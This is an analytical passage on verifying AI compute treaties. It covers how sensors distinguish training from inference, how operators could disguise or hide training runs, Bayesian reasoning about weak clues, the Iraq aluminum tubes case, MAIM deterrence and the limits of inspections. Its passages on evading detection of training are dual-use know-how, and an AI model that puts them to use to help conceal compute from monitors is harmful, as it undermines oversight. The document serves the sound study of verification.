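Training and inference use the same chips in different ways. In most large training runs, thousands of chips work in lockstep and exchange huge amounts of data, so their power use rises and falls together. Chips running inference for customers work in smaller, largely independent groups. In experiments, sensors on or near the chips have distinguished the two with at least 97 percent accuracy. However, these experiments used at most eight chips at a time, and the evidence for a whole data center comes from simulation.

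### What happens in a training step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the chips repeat the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the software compares the predictions with the real text and works back through the model to calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the error.

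Large runs divide the data among many copies of the model. Each copy calculates gradients from its own share, and the copies then exchange and combine them so that every copy makes the same change. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, a stage called the update, and the next step begins.

Wang, Singh and colleagues explain in *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) that a typical model layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A training step therefore takes about three times as many operations as a forward pass alone.

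Inference uses only the forward pass, so the chips have no gradients to exchange and no parameters to update. They first process the user's whole prompt at once, in a short burst of heavy computation called prefill. They then produce the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. For each new token, they must read the model's parameters from memory again, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time and the chips usually draw less power.

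### Power swings and network traffic

In ordinary large-scale training, no copy of the model can start the next step until the gradients from all the others have arrived. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes how this affects power use. Each chip can draw close to its maximum power while computing, then drop almost to its idle level while the chips exchange gradients. A single job can use more than 100,000 GPUs, so the total can swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts. In the job the engineers measured, the swings were strongest at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second, each lasting between a third of a second and five seconds.

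Power use also drops when much of a cluster pauses. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a facility's power use can fall within seconds from near full power toward an idle level of 20 to 25 percent of full power. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 H100 chips and their servers draw about 130 megawatts, so such a drop would cut demand by about 100 megawatts.

Inference makes power vary too, but users send requests at different times, so one group of chips may be in prefill while another is in decode, and the changes partly cancel out. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites earlier data from cloud data centers in which, at peak, training left about 3 percent of power capacity unused and inference left about 21 percent.

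Network traffic differs even more. At two bytes per gradient, each copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, has to send about 1.34 terabytes in every training step and receive as much. If a step takes ten seconds, that is 134 gigabytes a second in each direction. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compare this with a group of 72 chips running the same model for customers. These chips need to exchange only prompts and answers with the rest of the data center. At 10,000 tokens a second per chip and two bytes per token, this comes to about 1.4 megabytes a second, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the training traffic.

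This comparison covers only the traffic between copies of the model. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each copy may run on dozens of chips that constantly exchange data, even during inference. An inspector would therefore have to measure traffic at the points in the network that connect one copy to another.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two A100 chips each. Over five-minute periods, training sent an average of about 1 gigabyte a second between the servers, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes and image generation about 700 kilobytes. But loading a model onto the chips also caused a burst of heavy traffic, so a strict limit on traffic would raise a false alarm whenever an operator started a new service. The timing of training traffic is also distinctive. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) measured traffic from a model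 with 145 billion parameters and found that bursts alternated regularly with computation.

### How well can sensors recognize training?

Researchers identified computing jobs from this kind of data before the recent work on verification. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites classifiers, which are programs that learn from labeled examples how to sort new ones, that distinguished ten AI model designs with 95 percent accuracy. Four studies from 2026 test whether an inspector could use similar methods to tell if a chip is training a model.

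*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters built into NVIDIA chips, which record things like power, temperature and memory use. Software can read them once a second without slowing the chip or looking at the model or its data. A classifier trained on readings from one type of data center chip was more than 90 percent accurate on other types, but it often failed when moved from consumer chips to data center chips. The main weakness is that the readings pass through software the operator controls, so the method needs chips that protect the readings from tampering. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores timing and memory tests for cases where an inspector trusts neither the chip nor the server, but these tests mainly indicate how heavily the chip is being used.

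An inspector could avoid this problem by attaching a separate sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cable and measured the current 10 million times a second. The update at the end of each training step was the easiest part to recognize. The update is electrically quieter than the computation around it, and they think this is because its speed depends mainly on memory.

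Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but trained the detector only on recordings of the work the operator had declared. The detector flagged anything that looked different, so an inspector would need no examples of forbidden work, but would need a complete and honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the idle time.

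Fitting a probe to each of 100,000 chips would be a major undertaking. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied using a single meter for a whole facility instead. Their software searches for the rhythm of training, which repeats about once a second, and tracks changes in its speed. The meter would need to take only about two readings a second. They had no power data from a real facility, so they generated data with a model.

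| Source of the data | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counters inside the chip | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, with up to eight chips at once | 98.2 percent accuracy; flagged 3.06 percent of other work as training |
| Probe on the power cable, with labeled examples | 930 five-second recordings of one H200 chip, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work | 97 percent accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
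| Probe on the power cable, with recordings of declared work | 23.4 hours on one H200 chip, using a small model of 168 million parameters | Flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second periods of training; one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |
| Meter for a whole facility | Simulated five-minute periods | Detected at least 96 percent of training, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate |

These results are impressive, but small error rates matter at this scale. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work, so a positive result multiplies the odds that a chip is training by about 32 (98.9 ÷ 3.06). If those odds start at 1 to 20, one positive result raises them to about 1.6 to 1. At the same error rate, the classifier would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000 running only inference.

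A facility meter with a 1 percent false-alarm rate for each five-minute reading would raise about three false alarms a day, since it takes 288 readings a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the readings over a whole day, and this test raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. More readings help only if their errors are independent, so the test might do worse at a real facility, where a service that resembles training one day will probably still resemble it the next.

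Some inference resembles training. Wang and colleagues recorded 1,788 fine-tuning runs, which train an existing model further, and 405 inference runs on real chips. They found that inference power also rises and falls regularly when the chips always handle the same number of requests at once, because the requests tend to finish together and new ones then start together. Bulk jobs, such as processing a large archive of documents, can also have a steady rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues therefore caution that their meter detects a regular schedule, not training itself.

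### Habits of engineering

Enriching uranium means changing its isotope ratio, so no enrichment plant can avoid making material with an altered ratio. The power swings in AI training, by contrast, are a by-product of how engineers organize the work. Developers do not need them, and electricity suppliers would prefer to avoid them.

Swings in power draw at certain frequencies can damage the turbines in power stations. Choukse and colleagues tested several ways to smooth these swings, and NVIDIA has built power smoothing into its GB200 chips. A company could adopt such measures only to satisfy its electricity supplier, yet also make an inspector's power meter less useful.

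Researchers have also developed training methods that exchange gradients much less often, partly so that distant sites can work together. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, one of these methods cut the total traffic between servers from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The remaining bursts were still easy to distinguish from inference, but further advances could narrow the gap between training and inference traffic. That gap also applies mainly to training all of a model's parameters on large amounts of data, and methods that adjust only a small share of the parameters need less traffic.

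Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to tell apart from other work. Developers use it to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and an update makes the successful approaches more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it runs on the same kind of software that companies use to serve customers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which producing the attempts took roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and more than 90 percent of the time in each training step. In its own smaller tests, the share was about half.

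The probe experiments provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, in which the chips may do only inference for long stretches between updates. Every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp made contained at least one complete update, and Kimpson counted a five-second period as training only if it also contained one. Continuous monitoring might still catch the updates, but a short sample could easily miss them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

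Some traces of training are harder to avoid than others. Standard training methods all calculate gradients and write new parameter values to memory, and Rahman and Tajdari stress that the extra arithmetic of the backward pass uses energy. These steps constrain an operator, but they do not determine when the chips do the work or how regular the pattern is. An operator could also alter the pattern deliberately. Some disguises lower the detection rates in these studies, though hiding usually slows the work or requires extra computation.

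Inspectors would therefore have to keep retesting their methods on new chips and new ways of training. By contrast, the isotope ratio of natural uranium has stayed the same over the decades in which nuclear laboratories have improved their instruments.

### The same 29 days

Suppose an agreement sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Under an executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025, American developers had to report training runs above this size. A cluster has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it achieves 40 percent of that speed:

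**100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second**

**10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days**

The cluster could have spent those 29 days serving customers. If the site draws about 200 megawatts, it will use roughly 140 gigawatt-hours in that time. Busy inference could use nearly as much electricity as training, so inspectors could not tell from the monthly bill which the cluster had done.

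Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, suggested that satellites and other sensors might identify training by its heavy use of power and water. But Hickey also expected most inference for advanced models to stay in large data centers, which also need a lot of power and cooling.

Uranium particles can stay on a ledge for years, but a training run's power swings and network traffic end when the run does. An inspector who arrived on day 30 might find the chips serving customers, with no physical trace of what they had been doing the week before. The inspector would need power or traffic recordings made during the previous 29 days, because neither can be measured afterward.

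Even a perfect record that all the chips were training might not show whether the run had crossed the threshold. If the chips ran at 30 percent of their full speed instead of 40, the total after 29 days would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is legal without a declaration. At 50 percent, it would be 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have to be declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone only loosely constrain estimates of the total, because the energy needed for each operation varies.

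An inspector would also have to know which computations belonged to the same run. Ten separate experiments of 10²⁵ FLOP each would fill the same 29 days, and each would be below the threshold. At a site that regularly trains small models, detecting training would be very weak evidence of a violation, because a compliant operator would produce the same signal. It would be much stronger evidence at a site whose operator had declared only inference.

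### What is the model for?

Even if an inspector establishes that a run took place and crossed the threshold, the model could still be for medicine or for cyberattack. The software turns all training data into numbers, and the chips apply the same kinds of calculation to them. Two runs with the same model design, settings and amount of data need the same number of operations and exchange the same volume of gradients. Their power use would rise and fall in much the same way whether the text came from medical journals or from descriptions of software flaws, so the power trace would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of purpose.

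Instruments may be able to detect something about the content of training data. *TranScope* (2026) found that counters inside a processor could help reveal whether particular examples had been in a small model's training data. But this required detailed readings from the processor and examples to test, and the largest model in the published comparisons had 86 million parameters. This is far short of recognizing a military model with a sensor outside the building.

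Hickey explains that an AI model's purpose is hard to establish because the general models governments want for their economies can also strengthen their armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "distinguishability" for how easily other states can tell civilian uses of a technology from military ones. Hickey applies this idea to each stage of an AI model's development and rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data, and low to medium for computing power. It becomes high only when somebody connects the model to specialized military hardware.

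Hickey contrasts AI with Aegis, an American missile defense system. Aegis can stop only certain kinds of missile, so other governments can judge which threats it is meant for. Hickey says Vladimir Putin supported deploying it in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would have been little use against Russian missiles. A general AI model has no comparable physical limits. A model that helps doctors diagnose patients could also help medics decide which wounded soldiers to treat first.

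A model's purpose can also change after the main training run. Fine-tuning it for a new task takes far less data and computation than the original training. If fine-tuning took 1 percent of the computation in the 29-day example, the same cluster could finish in about seven hours, and the run would be far below the threshold. An inspector would have to read the fine-tuning data to learn the new purpose, though that data would reveal more than the broad mixture used at the start.

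Some training runs may have no single purpose to discover. A company can train a general model without knowing who will use it, then sell it to both a hospital and a defense ministry. Hickey expects the problem to grow as models become more general, because the skills that help with business planning also help with military planning.

This would be a severe problem for an agreement that banned only military models. It matters less for the agreement Daley proposes, because its inspectors would not have to judge purpose.

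## How does the lack of a signature change the value of a cover story?

A cover story works best when the visible evidence is about equally likely whether or not forbidden work is taking place. A government can achieve this by removing the traces of forbidden work, as Iran tried to do when it renovated the Kalaye Electric workshop. It can also do innocent work that leaves the same traces, as Iraq did when it made animal feed at Al Hakam.

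Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), written for CIA analysts, calls how well a piece of evidence separates rival explanations its "diagnosticity". The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* advises analysts to list the explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then delete any evidence that fits all the explanations equally well. Large chillers and a substation help show that a building is a data center, but an analyst who wants to know whether a declared data center is training a forbidden model should delete both from the grid.

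### What one piece of evidence can do

Suppose an analyst sees a 10 percent chance that a site is doing forbidden work, or odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises the odds to 100 to 9, or about 92 percent. Evidence with a ratio of 1.5 raises them to 1.5 to 9, or about 14 percent. The table also shows what happens when inspectors look for the trace and don't find it. All the figures are invented for illustration.

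| Trace | Cheating sites that have it | Innocent sites that have it | Suspicion if found | Suspicion if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique signature | 90 in 100 | 9 in 1,000 | 92% | 1% |
| Weak trace | 60 in 100 | 40 in 100 | 14% | 7% |

A few particles of nuclear material could refute Iran's claim that nobody had used any at Kalaye Electric. A data center operator doesn't need a claim that is so easy to refute, because it can say, perhaps truthfully, that the site serves paying customers.

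The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. If its operator set aside only 20,000 chips for the forbidden run, the run would take about 145 days, and the other 80,000 chips could serve customers throughout. An investigator who checked the customers, invoices and internet traffic would find that they were all real, because the cover story would be true for four-fifths of the chips.

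This kind of cover is also cheap, because the customers pay for it. The main cost of the deception is the income the diverted chips would have earned.

A refusal to answer questions would also be weak evidence of cheating, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Daley points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. A government with legal secrets at a site might refuse access as firmly as one that was cheating.

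### Adding up weak clues

An analyst would need about 12 independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, to match a single piece of evidence with a ratio of 100, since 1.5¹² is about 130. The analyst is unlikely to find that many at one data center, because many of the things visible there have the same cause and so aren't independent.

For example, customs records may show that a company has imported more AI chips. Satellite images then show new chillers, the utility reports higher demand, and the company advertises for engineers. If each clue had a ratio of 1.5 and all four were independent, together they would raise suspicion from 10 to 36 percent. But any company that installs more chips needs more cooling, power and staff, whatever it plans to compute. Once the analyst knows about the chips, the other three clues add almost nothing, and suspicion should stay near 14 percent.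 The correct calculation for two clues is:

**combined ratio = ratio of the first clue × ratio of the second clue, given the first**

Clues are more useful together if they have separate innocent explanations. An engineer's tip might come from a grudge, a gap in a chip inventory from bad bookkeeping, and a training-like rhythm in the power supply from a bulk processing job. All three are unlikely to occur at one innocent site. If each clue were five times as likely at a site hiding a training run as at an innocent one, together they would raise suspicion from 10 to 93 percent.

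American intelligence agencies made a serious mistake of this kind before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential review of that failure, describes an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who made up a story about mobile biological weapons facilities. The Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports from him on the subject between January 2000 and September 2001.

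If Curveball had invented his first report, he would probably have invented the rest too, so the hundredth added almost no evidence. An analyst who treated 100 of his reports as independent, gave each a ratio of only 1.05 and multiplied them would get about 131, stronger than the unique signature in the table. The commission found a similar problem in the president's daily intelligence briefing, where a steady flow of reports on one topic looked like confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

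### Hidden use and hidden sites

A cover story helps most when an operator hides a forbidden training run at a known site, where the run only has to look like the work the operator has declared.

The operator of a hidden site relies mainly on nobody finding it. If somebody does, the value of a cover story depends on whether the agreement requires operators to declare large sites. If it doesn't, the operator can say it kept quiet for commercial reasons, which is believable because many developers do. But when declaration is required, the operator can't explain the secrecy by saying that the site serves customers, because an innocent data center would have been declared.

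The strength of this evidence depends on how careful honest states are. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of all sites built for forbidden training are missing from the list. If honest operators forget to declare 1 site in 200, an unlisted site has a likelihood ratio of 100, and finding one raises suspicion from 10 to 92 percent. If they forget 1 in 10, the ratio is only 5 and suspicion rises to 36 percent. A declaration rule can therefore create something close to a unique signature, but only if innocent mistakes are rare.

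The owner of an undeclared site would need a different story, perhaps that the site was a bitcoin mine or too small to declare. Inspectors could check either claim by looking at the chips, without working out what the chips had computed.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers. The earlier evidence showed that this is too optimistic for smaller sites, but their case is stronger for the largest projects. They estimate that building underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

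A government with large declared data centers would therefore have good reasons to cheat inside one of them. It could start sooner and spend less than if it built a hidden site, and if a rival asked about the data center, most of its answer would be true. Hidden sites would become more attractive if monitoring at declared ones improved.

### Iraq's aluminum tubes

A true explanation can also fail to convince anyone. In March 2001, US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminum alloy. Iraq could have turned them into either rocket bodies or centrifuge rotors for enriching uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets.

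American agencies obtained samples of the tubes from a shipment seized abroad and disagreed about their purpose. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, and the Army's experts on conventional weapons said they would make poor rocket bodies. The Department of Energy, which had the most expertise in nuclear technology, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. In October 2002, a joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate, gave the majority view that the tubes were "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment program.

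All the agencies agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge. But a likelihood ratio also depends on how probable the purchase would be if Iraq were innocent. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy, according to the WMD Commission, as those in the 81-millimeter rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, so a rocket program would have ordered tubes like these.

A centrifuge program would probably have ordered different tubes. The Department of Energy said the ones Iraq ordered were too narrow and their walls too thick. A prototype that Iraq had built before the 1991 Gulf War could separate four to five times as much uranium as a centrifuge made from these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make enough material for one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The department noted that no country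 secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many centrifuges. The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could, and that the tubes resembled older designs. Still, the likelihood ratio was probably below 1, so the order should have slightly reduced suspicion of a centrifuge program.

Some of the missing information was easy to get. The Army's analysts said they didn't know the dimensions of Iraq's rockets, although the Department of Energy had circulated them within the government in August 2001. In September 2002, a CIA officer suggested finding the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

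The Army's analysts called Iraq's explanation "a poorly disguised cover story", and the CIA took a similar view. But Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets whether it was making rockets or hiding centrifuges. Its statement therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have changed anyone's mind. The commission concluded that some analysts had made their theory impossible to disprove by counting evidence both for and against it as support.

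The IAEA tested Iraq's explanation through inspections in the country. UN News (2003) reported that the agency made 139 inspections at some 106 locations in the first two months after inspectors returned, with the tubes as a main focus. Inspectors collected design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and interviewed Iraqi staff. It was unclear why Iraq wanted such precise tubes for simple rockets. The records showed that engineers had set the original specifications before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and that a series of committees had later changed them.

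On March 7, 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence of a plan to use the tubes in centrifuges and judged that rockets best explained the purchase. The Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* reports that a US Senate committee also concluded that the information available before the war had pointed to rockets.

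Some of Iraq's behavior still looked odd. Its rocket program had set tighter specifications for its tubes even though it had previously used tubes that fell short of them, and just before the war it was accepting poorer ones made in Iraq. The Survey Group attributed this largely to bureaucracy and fear. Engineers under pressure to fix inaccurate rockets had changed the specifications without working out what was wrong. Outsiders who expect innocent organizations to behave sensibly will underestimate how often those organizations produce suspicious evidence.

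### What honest states lose

Iraq's earlier lies made its later denials hard to believe. According to TIME, a declassified CIA review gave this as a central reason for the agency's mistake. The WMD Commission found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have forbidden weapons.

Even Iraq's attempts to comply could look like guilt. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented this at the UN as proof of obstruction. A Pentagon report later concluded that he and US intelligence had misread the conversation, which it described as an Iraqi attempt to cooperate that had backfired.

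A unique signature helps an honest state because the state can invite inspectors to check for one. In the table's example, suspicion of an innocent state starts at 10 percent and falls, on average, to about 2 percent after the strong test. The weak test barely helps the state, lowering average suspicion only to 9.9 percent, because 40 percent of innocent sites have the trace and look more suspicious after the test.

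Weak evidence also does little to change what governments already believe. Suppose one government starts at 10 percent suspicion and a more hostile one at 50 percent. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 moves them to 92 and 99 percent, so they nearly agree. With a ratio of 1.5, they end at 14 and 60 percent, still far apart. A dispute over an AI data center could therefore depend more on the accused state's reputation than on anything at the site.

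Iraq could at least show inspectors the rockets and paperwork from the 1980s. A state falsely accused of a secret training run might have no way to clear itself unless it had kept trustworthy records at the time.

### Deterrence when rivals cannot see clearly

Mistakes of this kind would be especially dangerous if states used force against suspicious projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rivals would sabotage any state that tried, first through covert interference and then, if necessary, through cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centers. The paper argues that this threat would deter states from trying, and calls the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM.

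MAIM can work without a treaty, but only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time and can tell it apart from ordinary business. Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on AI companies is fairly easy, and that a single unknown flaw in office messaging software or a phone could be enough at most of them. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, partly so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves consumers.

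The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot observe one another reliably enough. China might stockpile advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, and the United States might conclude that China was racing ahead. The United States might also miss a new model design that mattered more than the number of chips. Arnold cites the surprise of senior US officials in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had cost much less than its American rivals. He adds that progress may be sudden and spread over many laboratories, and that a state can hardly tell whether a spy wants to monitor its work or steal it.

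A simple rule shows why weak evidence might be enough to start an attack. A state that wants to minimize its expected losses would sabotage a project if:

**suspicion × cost of missing a real threat > (1 − suspicion) × cost of sabotaging an innocent project**

Suppose a state's leaders think that missing a real threat would be seven times as bad as sabotaging an innocent project. They would act once their suspicion passed 12.5 percent. At 10 percent they would wait, but a single clue that is 1.5 times as likely to appear when the threat is real would raise their suspicion to about 14 percent, and they would act. If their estimates were accurate, six out of seven projects they sabotaged at that level of suspicion would be innocent. The example is invented, but Arnold describes the same pressure, in which each side may strike early because it fears that the other is about to.

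In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to Arnold and other critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They think MAIM would reduce the danger by adding agreed steps of escalation, talks about which activities are unacceptable, and eventually verification. They also expect the most dangerous stage, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help, to last months or years before it produces superintelligence, giving rivals time to respond.

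The reply is persuasive about the danger of an unregulated race, but it does not solve the problem of observation. Starting with small acts of sabotage would make mistakes less damaging, but by the rule above, states would then act on weaker suspicion, so mistakes could become more common. The activity that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter, thousands of AI systems doing research, might also be hard to recognize, because much of the work would be inference on the same kinds of chips that serve customers.

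The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a similar assumption in an earlier proposal to enforce an AI treaty with airstrikes. The proposal works only if there is a level of progress that other states can detect and stop before it is too late. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks China would probably notice an American bid for superintelligence, because its intelligence services are capable and American companies are poorly protected. But an unexpected breakthrough could still surprise it. He considers verification crucial to sustaining such a standoff, since a state that doubts its rival's compliance will be tempted to break out first.

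Delaney also lists policies that would suit a government in favor of MAIM, including stopping short of the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals can see what its AI projects are doing. An honest state might clear itself of suspicion this way, but weaker security would also make its models easier to steal.

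## What can an inspection of a data center establish?

An inspector who walks through a data center can count the chips, trace the cables between them and compare both with what the operator declared. These checks are enough to estimate how much computation the site could do. They do not show what the site computed last month, because a chip looks the same whatever it has been running. The operator's software and records would show more, but they are what a rival would most like to copy.

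### What inspectors take away

To learn how a data center was used in the past, inspectors depend on records made while the chips were running. At an enrichment plant, they can learn about past production from the waste in the cylinders or dust on surfaces.

| | Enrichment plant | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Weight and isotopes of the uranium | Number and type of chips |
| Layout | Whether pipes and rooms match the declared design | Whether cables and rooms match the declared design |
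| Past work | Particles on surfaces, composition of the waste | Only what somebody recorded at the time |
| Changes between visits | Seals and cameras | Seals and cameras |

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools the IAEA uses. One is the physical inventory listing, in which a plant lists its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. A data center could list its chips, servers, memory, networking hardware and cooling systems in the same way. Counting the hardware is simple, but Krawec rates the feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such lists. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting immediately if governments let them in, and could install cameras to check that declared chips stay where they are.

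The IAEA uses its lists to calculate a material balance, which can expose a false record of production, but a balance of chips can show only that none have disappeared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes "a large leap" from locating a data center to determining how its operator uses it. The paper treats cameras, checks for hidden rooms and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements to stronger methods.

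How much inspectors can establish by counting chips depends on the rule they are enforcing. If an agreement capped the computing power that each country could own, they would have to count the declared chips and look for hidden ones, but they would not need to know what the chips were computing. Under the agreement Daley proposes, a count can at least clear small sites. At the speed assumed earlier, one chip performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year, so a site would need roughly 8,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ operations in that time. An inspector who finds 2,000 chips can rule out that the site reached that total alone. However, inspectors who clear small sites one by one could miss a run spread across several of them. At a site with 100,000 chips, an inspector can conclude from the count only that a violation was possible.

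Inspectors could also stay at a site permanently. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists in-person inspectors as one way to monitor declared chip clusters continuously. It notes that American slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector on site.

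In both precedents, inspectors can see or measure what matters, a missile or a carcass. An inspector who lived in a server hall could make sure that nobody added or removed chips, but the racks would look the same whether they were training a model or running one.

### Reaching the right site and recognizing the violation

To catch a violation, inspectors have to visit the right place and recognize what they find there. If visits are independent of one another:

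**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − chance of reaching the site × chance of recognizing the violation)^(number of visits)**

Suppose inspectors make ten visits. The table compares a violation that leaves a clear trace with one that leaves almost none, using invented figures.

| Chance that a visit reaches the right site | Chance of recognizing the violation there | Chance of detection after ten visits |
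|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 86% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% | 40% |

With the same number of visits and the same chance of choosing the right site, the lower recognition rate cuts the probability of detection from 86 percent to 10 percent. Inspectors would need about 200 visits at the low rate to do as well as ten visits at the high one. Even if they knew where to look and made all ten visits to the right site, they would miss the violation 60 percent of the time.

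These figures are probably too optimistic, because an operator who hides a training run well enough to fool inspectors once will often fool them again in the same way. In the extreme case, inspectors could recognize 5 percent of violations and would never recognize the rest. Ten visits, each with a 20 percent chance of reaching the right site, would then detect only 4.5 percent of violations. UNSCOM had a similar difficulty at Al Hakam, a plant it visited for years without being able to prove what it was for. Recording workloads while they run could improve detection far more than extra visits would.

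### When most alarms are false

Inspectors can also see a violation where there is none. Suppose one site in 1,000 is cheating, and a test detects 90 percent of violations but wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites. Among 10,000 sites, ten are cheating, and the test flags nine of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 innocent sites, so only 9 of the about 109 flagged sites, or 8 percent, are cheating. If the test relied on a signature nearly unique to cheating, found at only 1 innocent site in 100,000, about 99 percent of the flagged sites would be cheating.

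When 92 percent of flags are false, one detection doesn't settle whether a government cheated, because the government and its allies can plausibly say that this flag is false too. This weakens the argument that inspections deter secret cheating because a cheater has to escape notice every time, while inspectors have to catch it only once. Deterrence depends on the chance of a flag multiplied by the chance that others then act on it. If they act on one flag in ten, a test that catches 90 percent of violations leads to punishment for only 9 percent of violations.

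Acting on every flag would be worse, because governments would punish about 11 innocent operators for each guilty one and an honest state would have much less reason to comply.

A flag is more useful as a reason to look again. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) designs a fleet of spacecraft that would use radiation to check satellites for hidden nuclear warheads. The fleet would have a 90 percent chance of detecting a single warhead and would wrongly flag at most about ten satellites. A spacecraft would then examine each flagged satellite from a shorter distance or with a higher dose. In the data center example, a second flag from an equally accurate test would raise the chance that a site is cheating from 8 to 89 percent, provided the two tests' errors were independent. But unlike a warhead, which would still be in the satellite, a training run may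 have finished before the second inspection.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several responses to an ambiguous finding, in order of severity. Inspectors could ask for clarification, then concentrate on the suspicious site or its staff, then request access to information they would not normally see. In an extreme case, they could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. A shutdown would be very expensive, but it would stop any violation under way at those clusters.

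Deterring most cheating is also easier than stopping it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have agreed to restrain AI development. In one example, the other side has 12 months to discover a secret project before it gives the cheating country a profitable lead. A 32 percent chance of discovery in that time is just enough to make cheating no more attractive than complying, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

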